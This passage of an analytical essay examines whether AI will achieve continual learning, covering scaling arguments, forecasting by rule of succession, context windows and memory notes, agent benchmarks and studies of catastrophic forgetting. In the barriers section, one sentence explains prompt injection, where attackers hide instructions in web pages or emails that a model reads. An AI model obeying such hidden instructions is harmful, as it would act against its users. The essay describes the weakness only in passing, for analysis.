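| Training method | Pretrained transformers with fine-tuning | Same as GPT-2 | RL on answers a computer can check |
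| Procedure at time of use | No change | Examples in the context window | Written steps and longer thinking |
| What remains | A dependable grasp of the physical world | Keeping the lesson after the session | Long work without slips, and answers nobody can check |

Other reasonable dates would give different results. Reasoning took only 15 months if we count it as solved when Minerva passed 40% on MATH. Few-shot learning took six years if the measure is Omniglot's own character task, which a small specialised network solved in 2021. Lake and his colleagues also had not called few-shot learning impossible for neural networks.

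### What counts as a modest change

Amodei's argument requires that scale produced most of the progress and that the changes of method were modest. The number of cases that fit, out of the three, depends on how large a change counts as modest.

If "modest" covers only more compute and data for the same kind of network and training objective, only few-shot learning fits, because GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2. If it also covers new training stages and new ways of using a pretrained transformer, reasoning fits too. Common sense still doesn't fit, because researchers invented the transformer six years after Levesque proposed his test. All three cases fit only if "modest" covers any improvement to neural networks.

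With a definition that broad, the prediction amounts to little more than a claim that somebody will solve the problem somehow. Suppose one of Sutton's former students builds an agent that updates its weights every day and learns a job as well as a person does. Amodei could count the agent as a success for scaling because it would be a neural network that used a lot of compute, even though Sutton has long argued that language models are the wrong route.

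A forecast would be more useful if it specified the method in advance. Amodei could predict, for example, that a pretrained transformer with frozen weights will pass Patel's video-editor test by a certain year. Success with a new method of updating weights would then count against his prediction.

### Barriers that haven't fallen

A list of things that critics wrongly called impossible includes, by definition, only barriers that fell. A fair estimate of how often barriers fall has to include the ones that remain.

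Hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, are one example. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that in about two years "we won't still talk about" them. According to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), AI was still struggling with hallucination and long-term planning in April 2026. Hallucination is less of a problem where something outside the model checks its claims. If a coding agent invents a function, for example, the error soon shows up because the program won't run.

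Reliability has improved but is still too low for many jobs. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, unreliability would be the most likely reason. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Narayanan discussed agents that shop or plan a wedding. Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute would make such agents reliable without new innovations.

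Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues used thousands of workers' evaluations to measure progress on ordinary tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. At 70%, a model would complete five such tasks in a row only about 17% of the time, if its failures were independent. If recent trends continue, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, though only at minimally sufficient quality. Whole projects are much harder, and MIT FutureTech put the failure rate on remote freelance projects at over 95% in April 2026.

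These results also cast doubt on the idea that a barrier falls on a particular date. Mertens and colleagues compare progress to a rising tide, because models improve gradually on many tasks at once. Reliability can be described as a barrier that is falling or as one that has stood since 2023, depending on whether the observer is an optimist or a sceptic.

Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attempts to cause mistakes, has resisted progress for longer. Researchers reported in 2013 that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Language models have a related weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that this problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

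Robotics is a mixed case. In 1967 the philosopher and early AI critic Hubert Dreyfus argued that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play table tennis. Papert (1968) ridiculed the claim in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. By 2024 a Google DeepMind robot could beat beginners and some intermediate players. Ege Erdil complained in 2025 that he couldn't ask Claude to pick up a cup. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *You Better Mechanize* that he had seen robots do this with a language model of only 27 billion weights. But no robot yet matches a person at general household work.

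The most relevant case for continual learning is coherence over a long conversation. In March 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett debated their forecasts on a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Barnett, the more optimistic of the two, said that after a few hours a model would forget even the broad outline of a conversation. He thought this might change within a few years, but he was hesitant because people had been predicting it for a while and it had never quite happened.

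Selection also hides some successes. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions about a text. Models gained all of these abilities within a decade, but people who remember only famous disputes may leave them out when counting past successes. An unbiased count would need a list of barriers written in advance, with a rule for deciding when each one had been overcome.

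### An illustrative calculation

A simple way to turn the record into a number is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it gives this chance that the next trial will succeed:

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before the first trial, every possible success rate was equally likely. If all three earlier barriers count as successes, the rule gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, that the next one will be overcome. But if the forecast is that scale alone will solve continual learning, only few-shot learning counts as a success, and the probability is 40%. If the forecast also allows new training stages, two of the three count, and the probability is 60%.

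The 80% also has no date attached. Patel already expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, so the useful question is when. The table has three falls after 8, 5 and 3 years, which makes three falls in 16 years of standing, or a rate λ of 3/16 a year for each barrier. If that rate is constant, the chance that a barrier falls within *t* years is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

For three years, this comes to 43%. If three other barriers that an optimist might forget have stood for ten years each, the record has three falls in 46 years. The rate then drops to 3/46 a year, and the chance of a fall within three years drops to 18%, less than half the earlier forecast.

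The starting date matters just as much. Researchers noticed catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago, so continual learning could itself count as a barrier that has stood that long. Adding it to the original three cases gives a 16% chance that it will be overcome within three years. Counting from Patel's June 2025 essay instead gives about 40%.

Three cases are far too few to make any of these figures very reliable. Even if every assumption behind the 43% figure were correct, a standard 90% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 69%.

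The three cases also aren't independent, because large pretrained transformers contributed to all of them. The record may therefore be closer to one success than to three. The rule of succession gives 67% after one success in one trial.

The rate probably hasn't been constant either, since spending on compute and the number of researchers have both grown. Part of the apparent acceleration from 8 to 5 to 3 years comes from starting the count at a later stage of the research. Levesque proposed his test before anyone had built a large transformer, while the researchers who gave the warnings of 2021 were already testing such models.

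### Which past to extend

Alexander's calculation showed how much an estimate can depend on its reference class, the set of past cases behind it. Erdil found the same difficulty with trends, arguing in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) that most forecasts of short timelines extend a trend without saying which one. He put the value of all the world's remote work at about $20 trillion a year and asked how long the revenue of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, would take to reach that level. The answer was seven or eight years if revenue kept growing exponentially, but centuries if it followed the straight line that had fitted since early 2023. He considered the straight line too pessimistic but expected exponential growth to slow, and settled on about 20 years.

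Another approach is to extrapolate from forecasters' past revisions. Barnett asked Erdil why, if new evidence kept shortening his forecast, he didn't shorten it all at once. Erdil had recently cut his forecast for the automation of all remote work from 40 years to 30, but he didn't think he had revised his view often enough to show a bias. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares the published forecasts of well-known researchers. Most moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, several moved to later ones during 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. These reversals make the next revision hard to predict.

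Erdil also explained why he hadn't shortened his forecast further. In a comment in *All of Ege Erdil's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that reasoning had sped up but that agency (the ability to pursue a goal independently) and coherence over long contexts had stayed "on trend". Any average rate of progress would hide this difference. Fast improvement on examinations may be weak evidence of how fast a model will improve at keeping track of months of work.

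### The opposite induction

In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the sceptic Dreyfus (2012) argued that AI researchers repeatedly mistook an early success for the first step on a continuous path to full intelligence. He pointed out that climbing a hill gives nobody reason to think they will reach the sky by continuing. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, early researchers believed they had simulated the essential process of human thought, so a fully intelligent machine seemed only a short step away.

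The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar case in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She described cycles in which confident forecasts attracted money and disappointment followed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the mid-2010s, journalists and car companies predicted that self-driving cars would be common by 2020.

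Mitchell attributed this overconfidence to several mistakes, including the belief that progress on narrow tasks leads steadily towards general intelligence. Another was describing a program with a human word such as "learn" or "understand" and then crediting it with everything the word implies. If a company calls a feature that stores a user's preferences "continual learning", people may likewise assume that the model can now master a job.

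This induction suffers from selection bias too, because failed forecasts make better stories than modest ones that came true. It is also better evidence about when something will happen than about whether it is possible. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost 40, so the sceptics were right about the date, but anyone who said it would never happen was wrong, as Dreyfus was about table tennis.

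Confident claims about what machines can't do also have a poor record. Erdil cites Frey and Osborne, who wrote in an influential 2013 economics paper that computers could do only what programmers could specify as rules. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Later in the decade, some economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, but that description soon looked too narrow once AI systems could write and draw.

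Dreyfus and Mitchell were also mainly concerned with forecasts of full intelligence. Their history is a good reason to doubt, as Patel does, that continual learning is the last thing missing, but it is much weaker evidence about when models will gain this one ability. Erdil expressed the same doubt to Barnett, saying that the idea of having only "one or two things left" had a poor track record. Researchers used to call some problems "AI-complete", meaning that a solution to one would solve all the others, but neither man thought this idea was still useful.

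### What each new ability cost

In Barnett's optimistic version of the count, AI overcame the barriers in game playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such domains remained, he said, AI would get through them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that developers had increased training compute about a billionfold over the period and couldn't keep doing so. Barnett agreed that this was a very good point.

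A month later, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed the argument on Patel's podcast. Both had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu said that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about ten years. He said models had gained a major ability roughly once every three years, or once every three orders of magnitude of compute. He suggested that the abilities still missing included coherence over long periods, agency and a full understanding of images and sound.

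At the same rate, those three abilities would need about nine more orders of magnitude of compute. Besiroglu thought there was room for only three or four more, enough for one more ability, before AI took up a sizeable share of the world's output.

Patel objected that new abilities had often required little extra compute. Turning a pretrained model into a competent chatbot took perhaps 1% more, and training it to reason also used a small fraction of the total. He thought agency might require just as little. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy only because of everything developers had already built. In 2015 they would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of tokens of text, and ways to make a huge model run fast enough to practise. Patel said that they now had this foundation. Erdil wasn't convinced that it was the right one, since AlphaZero had also looked like a foundation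 but worked poorly when researchers tried to apply it to mathematics.

Mowshowitz thought the history of reasoning counted against Besiroglu's argument. If a problem that looked insurmountable in 2015 later looked simple, better tools could make the next one look simple too. He also pointed out that developers keep getting more from the same compute through more efficient training, new training methods and better software around the model. He expected the missing abilities to be highly correlated, so progress on one would bring progress on others.

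Besiroglu's estimate of the compute needed to overcome each barrier is also weak because compute grew throughout the decade, so any three events spread evenly across it would appear to require three orders of magnitude each. This can be misleading, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gain in mathematics without enlarging the network. However, Besiroglu was right that a final step that takes little compute can depend on earlier steps that took much more, as R1-Zero's RL depended on its pretraining.

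Erdil thinks more compute will help solve the problem only indirectly. He told Barnett that training GPT-6, 7 or 8 probably wouldn't give models agency. He expected developers to use more compute to find a new method and then scale it up. On this account, the remaining orders of magnitude of compute limit how many experiments researchers can run, but they don't determine which ability models will gain next.

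### What makes the cases alike

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher John Norton argued that no general formula makes an induction sound, and that an induction's strength comes from facts about its subject. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can expect all bismuth to do so, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. A few samples of wax melting at 91°C don't justify the same expectation about all wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

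The things critics said AI couldn't do may have little in common besides the critics' doubt, which doesn't affect how hard a problem is. To predict anything about continual learning from the earlier cases, an optimist needs some fact about how models gained those abilities that also applies to continual learning.

One possible explanation for the earlier successes is that training could reward each ability cheaply, through text prediction or answers a computer can check, and that models already showed some of the ability. Continual learning doesn't yet fit these conditions well, because a training exercise that lasts for months is expensive and ordinary jobs provide few clear measures of success.

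The same explanation helps account for barriers that have lasted. OpenAI researchers pointed out in 2025 that standard tests give a model credit for a lucky guess and none for answering "I don't know", which encourages false statements. Training mostly improves a model's average response, while an attacker searches for its worst one. Robot developers have no equivalent of the internet's text to train on. But an explanation is easy to fit to a handful of cases when their outcomes are already known. A better test would be whether continual learning improves quickly once developers find an easy way to reward it.

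Erdil makes a similar distinction. He thinks extending a trend works well for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level, but for tasks they can't do at all, forecasters should ask what the task requires. The resources a human brain uses are sufficient: about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years of learning, a lifetime's data, and a learning algorithm that fits in the genome and is therefore under 100 megabytes. Developers already have the compute and, for most tasks, the data, so they mainly lack the algorithm.

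Erdil then estimated how long the search might take. Evolution could have used at most about 10⁴⁵ operations to find the brain's algorithm, and AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰, by his upper estimate. If each tenfold step between these figures is equally likely to succeed, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 steps. That gives a 20% chance of human-level AI, which he halved in case the model was wrong. He thought the true figure was probably well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

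The equal steps are as much a guess as the assumptions behind the rule of succession, and the estimate covers human-level AI as a whole. But the brain does show that a system can learn continually with an amount of compute developers now have, though not that language models are close to doing so. How close they are depends partly on whether the temporary learning in a context window is a weak form of continual learning. If it is, forecasters have a trend to extend, but otherwise they have no more evidence than someone in 2017 who tried to predict mathematical reasoning from AlphaZero's success at chess.

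## Whether long contexts and written notes can replace learning on the job

Amodei argues that models may not need to change their weights after release, because learning in a context window is like how people learn on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei pointed out that a model can take in a million tokens at once, which would take him days or weeks to read.

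That is about right for reading. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which would fill a window of 20 million tokens even if experience arrived only at reading speed. Patel suggested that six months of experience might take 10 million to 100 million tokens. He also said that users notice models getting worse at using very long contexts, so a large window can still work badly when it is nearly full.

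### Coding as the test case

Amodei's best evidence is that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks experience at their company. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, and others used to write low-level programs for AI chips by hand but now have Claude do it. But as Patel pointed out, a codebase serves as a written memory, which most jobs lack.

A codebase is also better than most written records because it contains the whole product and a model can check its understanding by running the program. A sales team's emails, by contrast, show what a client said but often not why the client left.

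Another possible explanation for Amodei's observation is that users don't complain about the model's inexperience because they supply the missing knowledge themselves. The engineer who gives Claude a task usually knows the company well, chooses the task, explains it and checks the result.

### What a long context costs

Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, because developers only have to train models on them and then serve them to users.

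The cost of serving comes from how a transformer looks back at earlier text. For every token, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. To process a new token, the head compares the token's query *q* with the key *kᵢ* of every token so far. It then adds up their values *vᵢ*, giving more weight to the closer matches:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

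Here *d* is the length of each key. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the system stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token.

Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a token's keys and another 1,024 for its values, at two bytes each. The cache of these numbers takes up about 330 kilobytes per token, or 330 gigabytes for a million tokens. The weights of a 100-billion-weight model take up only 200 gigabytes, and all users share them, whereas each user needs a separate cache. At 100 million tokens, the cache would take up 33 terabytes. Reading also gets slower, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens.

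Developers can reduce the memory that long contexts require by storing fewer numbers per token or by letting some layers look back only a short way. This supports Amodei's view that the problem is an engineering one. He attributed the drop in quality to developers training a model on short contexts and then serving it with long ones. Patel replied that training on longer contexts would mean training on fewer examples with the same compute.

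### What a summary leaves out

The software that runs an agent, called a harness, decides what goes into the agent's context and can keep it short. When the context window is nearly full, the harness can have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. It can also let the model write notes to a file, or store many short memories and fetch the ones that look relevant.

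Suppose an agent proposes five clips from a podcast and the host rejects two, because one contains a joke that makes sense only after the previous question and the other cuts a guest off in a way that makes her sound unkind. The agent summarizes this as "Host rejected clips 2 and 4 and prefers clips under a minute." The next week, it proposes a 40-second clip of a joke without its set-up. The summary was accurate but left out the host's reasons, which were the useful part of the feedback.

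Patel complained in 2025 that Claude Code undid an improvement after summarising a session, which is an example of the same problem. A better summary would have kept the reason for the improvement, but the model has to decide what to keep before it knows what the next task will require.

### Learning from supplied material

If long contexts can replace experience, a model should be able to learn unfamiliar material from documents in its context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents. To keep models from relying on their training, experts invented much of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, or altered real facts. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

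In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery using a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual contained no such command. But its alternative left out the required request for airspace and didn't fill in which drone to send or where.

These scores make the models look worse at learning than they are. An answer passed only if it met every criterion on a list of about 17. If its mistakes were independent, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would pass only about 24% of the time. The models were clearly learning from the documents, but not reliably enough for work in which one omission ruins the result.

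The results also suggest that a larger context window wouldn't be enough. The inputs averaged about 10,400 tokens, roughly a hundredth of the million that Amodei mentioned, yet more than half of GPT-5.1's failures still involved ignoring something in the material, and over 60% involved misusing it (many answers did both). Every model did worse as inputs got longer, although the tasks with longer inputs may also have been harder.

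Models had particular trouble with tasks that required them to work out a rule from data instead of reading it. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of these tasks, compared with 25.3% of those that supplied specialist knowledge directly. This matters for Patel's objection because new employees learn a lot of their job from how things turn out and only some of it from manuals.

The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for helping models with these tasks improved little on giving the models the full material.

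### Comparing agents with and without experience

A high score on a later task doesn't show that an agent has learned, because the agent may have been able to do it from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system on a sequence of related problems and then had it attempt the same problems without any memory of the others. They measured the share of the possible improvement that experience produced:

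gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent earns more by using fewer queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

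The best system gained 25.4% from experience across six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and software. With that gain, a system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience would reach about 55, recovering about a quarter of the 60 points it had missed. The table compares ways of keeping experience, all using the same model.

| What the system kept | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
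| The whole history, in the context window | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| A coding agent's session, summarised when long | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Short memories, fetched when relevant (Mem0) | 20.2% | – |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% | – |
| Notes that the model rewrites as it works | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Notes did worse than the full history with both models. But the margins of error are wide, and Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, so the test doesn't show that every memory system does worse. Agents also tended to hold on to early mistakes after feedback contradicted them. Storing more memories would not fix this, because the agent also has to notice when a memory is out of date.

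The software results pose a problem for both sides. The best system gained very little from experience with a codebase. Asawa and colleagues chose problems that left room for improvement, so the model probably missed something it could have learned, though Amodei could say that it learned all it needed by rereading the code each time.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, made a similar comparison with newer models. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine learning tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. They either kept their session and files throughout or started afresh on every task. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents' best solutions were ahead by an average of 24.0 points out of 100, but the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points by the deadline.

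The experienced agents mostly benefited by reaching a working solution sooner. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced much better final solutions, by 7.6 points on average, while the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse with experience. This could mean that a capable enough model doesn't need experience, as Amodei's strong claim suggests. But both models already scored about 80 when starting afresh, which left less room to improve. An agent can also rediscover a good forecasting method in half an hour, but not a fact such as what a client said in March.

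Qin and colleagues also tested written notes separately. Every agent began each task in a new session, with notes from earlier tasks in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Three of the four models produced better first solutions with relevant notes than with unrelated ones, but then improved more slowly. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated notes improved the final result about as much as relevant ones, so the notes may have helped mainly by encouraging good habits. In one case, very specific notes kept Sonnet using an inferior type of forecasting model.

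Notes can also hurt an agent's performance when it applies them to the wrong kind of task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had a coding agent make 12 rounds of repairs. When it tested its notes and used each one only on the kind of task it came from, its average score was 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory. When all tasks shared one memory, it scored slightly lower than that agent. Part of the weakness of notes therefore comes from how they are organised, which developers can improve without changing the model's weights.

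None of these tests resembles six months in a job. The longest sequence in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark has 90 steps, and Qin and colleagues' series last at most two and a half hours. Longer sequences would give agents more to learn from but would also force them to summarise more often.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn by acting. Its small games come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how far a system gets and how many actions it needs compared with people. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the organisation's paper on it.

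ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different scores for September. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the context. The weights were the same in both. The gap was large at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
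|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

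OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize ran the Astra comparison itself. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

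The gap shows how much a frozen model can learn when its harness preserves what the model has worked out. Astra's best runs relied on summaries, which is evidence against a general pessimism about them. With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here, because models usually need more experience than people to learn the same thing.

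However, these games suit written notes unusually well because their rules never change and a few symbols can describe the whole state of a game. Astra invented a compact notation for positions and plans, which included the player's coordinates and facing direction. Nobody has a comparable notation for what makes a podcast clip interesting.

The scores also measure learning only within one game. A test of continual learning would check whether Astra played its twentieth game better because of the previous nineteen, or could still play an old game well after a month of other work. The 37-point gap doesn't measure either. It also doesn't mean that the model could learn only two-thirds as well without OpenAI's help, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to decide for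 itself what to write down.

### Evidence from work

Patel challenged Amodei with a 2025 study of experienced developers working on software projects they already knew. The developers believed that AI had made them more productive, but by Patel's account it had made them 20% less so. They had experience with the projects that the models lacked. The result doesn't show that this difference caused the drop in productivity, since the developers might also have lost time writing requests and correcting mistakes. The models have also improved greatly since then.

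Amodei replied that the benefit inside Anthropic was unmistakable. He estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by 15% to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. A company would get a 20% speed-up if AI removed a sixth of its work and left the rest unchanged, so his estimate could be right even if models wrote most of the code and people did nearly everything else. The estimate is also for people and models working together, so it can't show whether a model could do the job without the knowledge its users provide.

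Amodei thought that models were held back outside software partly because they had difficulty operating a computer. He recalled that their scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. His imagined AI video editor would need this skill as much as memory, because it would have to find and watch old interviews before starting work. But Patel's tasks, such as choosing clips from a transcript, needed only text, and he still could not teach the models to do them better.

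The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a much wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five linked assignments for 89 roles, in fields including finance, healthcare and law. Agents could keep notes and skills and had to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it could revise its work once after feedback. It completed all five in 23.3% of the series.

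A system that passed each assignment 75% of the time and learned nothing would complete all five about 24% of the time, so that drop is not evidence of a failure to learn. The exam also had no comparison with agents that started each series afresh, so it can't show how much their notes helped. It does show that agents still struggle with connected professional work even when they can keep a record of it.

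None of these studies measured whether an agent that has spent six months with one employer does the job better than a new copy of the same model, which is the comparison Patel's video-editor test requires. An employer could run it by giving both agents the same new assignments, letting the experienced one keep its notes and history, and having someone judge the results without knowing which agent produced them.

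## Whether weight updates become easier as models grow

If notes and long contexts can't hold everything a model learns on the job, developers will have to update its weights after release. People who trust scaling might expect this to become easier as models grow, because a larger network has more room for new material. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by training networks of different sizes on one task after another. Some looked for catastrophic forgetting, and others looked for loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things after long training.

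### How one task overwrites another

A network with only two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. It takes two inputs and gives this answer:

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 1. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the right answer is 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
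|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After then training on B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on both together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on A raises both weights equally. B's second input is zero, so training on B can correct its error only by lowering w₁, which halves the answer to A. The network can fit both tasks, as the last row shows, but B's examples don't push w₂ up to 1. Adding examples of A would do this, which is why developers mix old material with new, a technique called replay. If A had used only the second input, the tasks would have shared no weights and training on B would not have changed the answer to A.

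*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) showed the same thing in a language model with two million weights. The researchers trained it to add three-digit numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, and finally add while keeping only the last three digits. Training on each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. When they repeated the training, they had a frozen copy of the model write examples of the old tasks before each new task, and mixed these into the training data. The forgetting disappeared, although they had stored no old data.

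### Why two studies of size disagreed

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, worked mostly with image classifiers, which they pretrained on about 14 million pictures. They then trained each network to recognise five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer), followed by five more (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). A network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five classes while learning the second five. One with 86.7 million weights lost less than half a percent.

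Larger size reduced forgetting only in pretrained networks. Networks that started from random weights forgot more, and making them larger brought no clear improvement. Ramasesh and colleagues also found that larger pretrained networks had less overlap between their internal representations of different kinds of picture, which brings them closer to the harmless case where two tasks share no weights.

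Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in language models. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ on five writing tasks in turn, including simplifying text and writing headlines. They then tested its general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Weights | MMLU score before | MMLU score after all five tasks | Average drop, as a share of the starting score |
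|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The smallest model started barely above that and had little room to fall, while the largest lost nearly all of its lead over guessing. The figures in the last column may therefore rise mainly because larger models knew more to begin with, as Luo and colleagues suggest. On tests of reasoning, the largest model also lost a bigger share of its score than the smallest (13.6% against 6.7%) but still finished with a higher score (49.2% against 42.0%). On reading comprehension, the 3-billion-weight model had the largest average drop.

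The studies also differed in how they set the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, and in what they measured. Ramasesh and colleagues tried many learning rates and compared the best trade-off each network could reach. Luo and colleagues used one learning rate for every size, and it may have suited some sizes better than others. Ramasesh and colleagues mostly measured whether a network kept a narrow skill it had just learned, whereas Luo and colleagues measured broad knowledge from pretraining, and an employee's assistant would need to keep both the skill and the knowledge.

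### Size and spare room

Later studies disagree about whether larger models forget less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, cite Luo's study as evidence that they do, although it found the opposite. In their own test, they fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but training to high accuracy in chemistry substantially reduced other abilities at all three sizes. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most of the abilities it measured. But *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and that larger ones kept more.

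Marek and colleagues offer an explanation that fits many of these results. A language model can store roughly two to four bits per weight, so a small model trained on a huge amount of text is nearly full, and new material has to displace old. They pretrained a model with six million weights on English and some Spanish, then trained it further on Spanish while penalising changes to its earlier predictions. A version pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English, but a version pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

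Marek and colleagues found that among models that predicted text equally well, the larger ones forgot less, though replay reduced forgetting much more than size did. Size therefore helps, provided the developer doesn't use the extra capacity for more pretraining. Developers often do, because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run than a large one with less.

The amount of new material matters as well. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), further training raised the loss on old text by 3.1 nats per token in a model with 160 million weights, but by only 0.10 in one with 12 billion. The larger increase means that the smaller model typically gave the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability it gave before. But the larger models had been trained on much less new text per weight. They forgot more when the researchers trained them for longer, and the study describes forgetting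 in large models as "deferred rather than absent".

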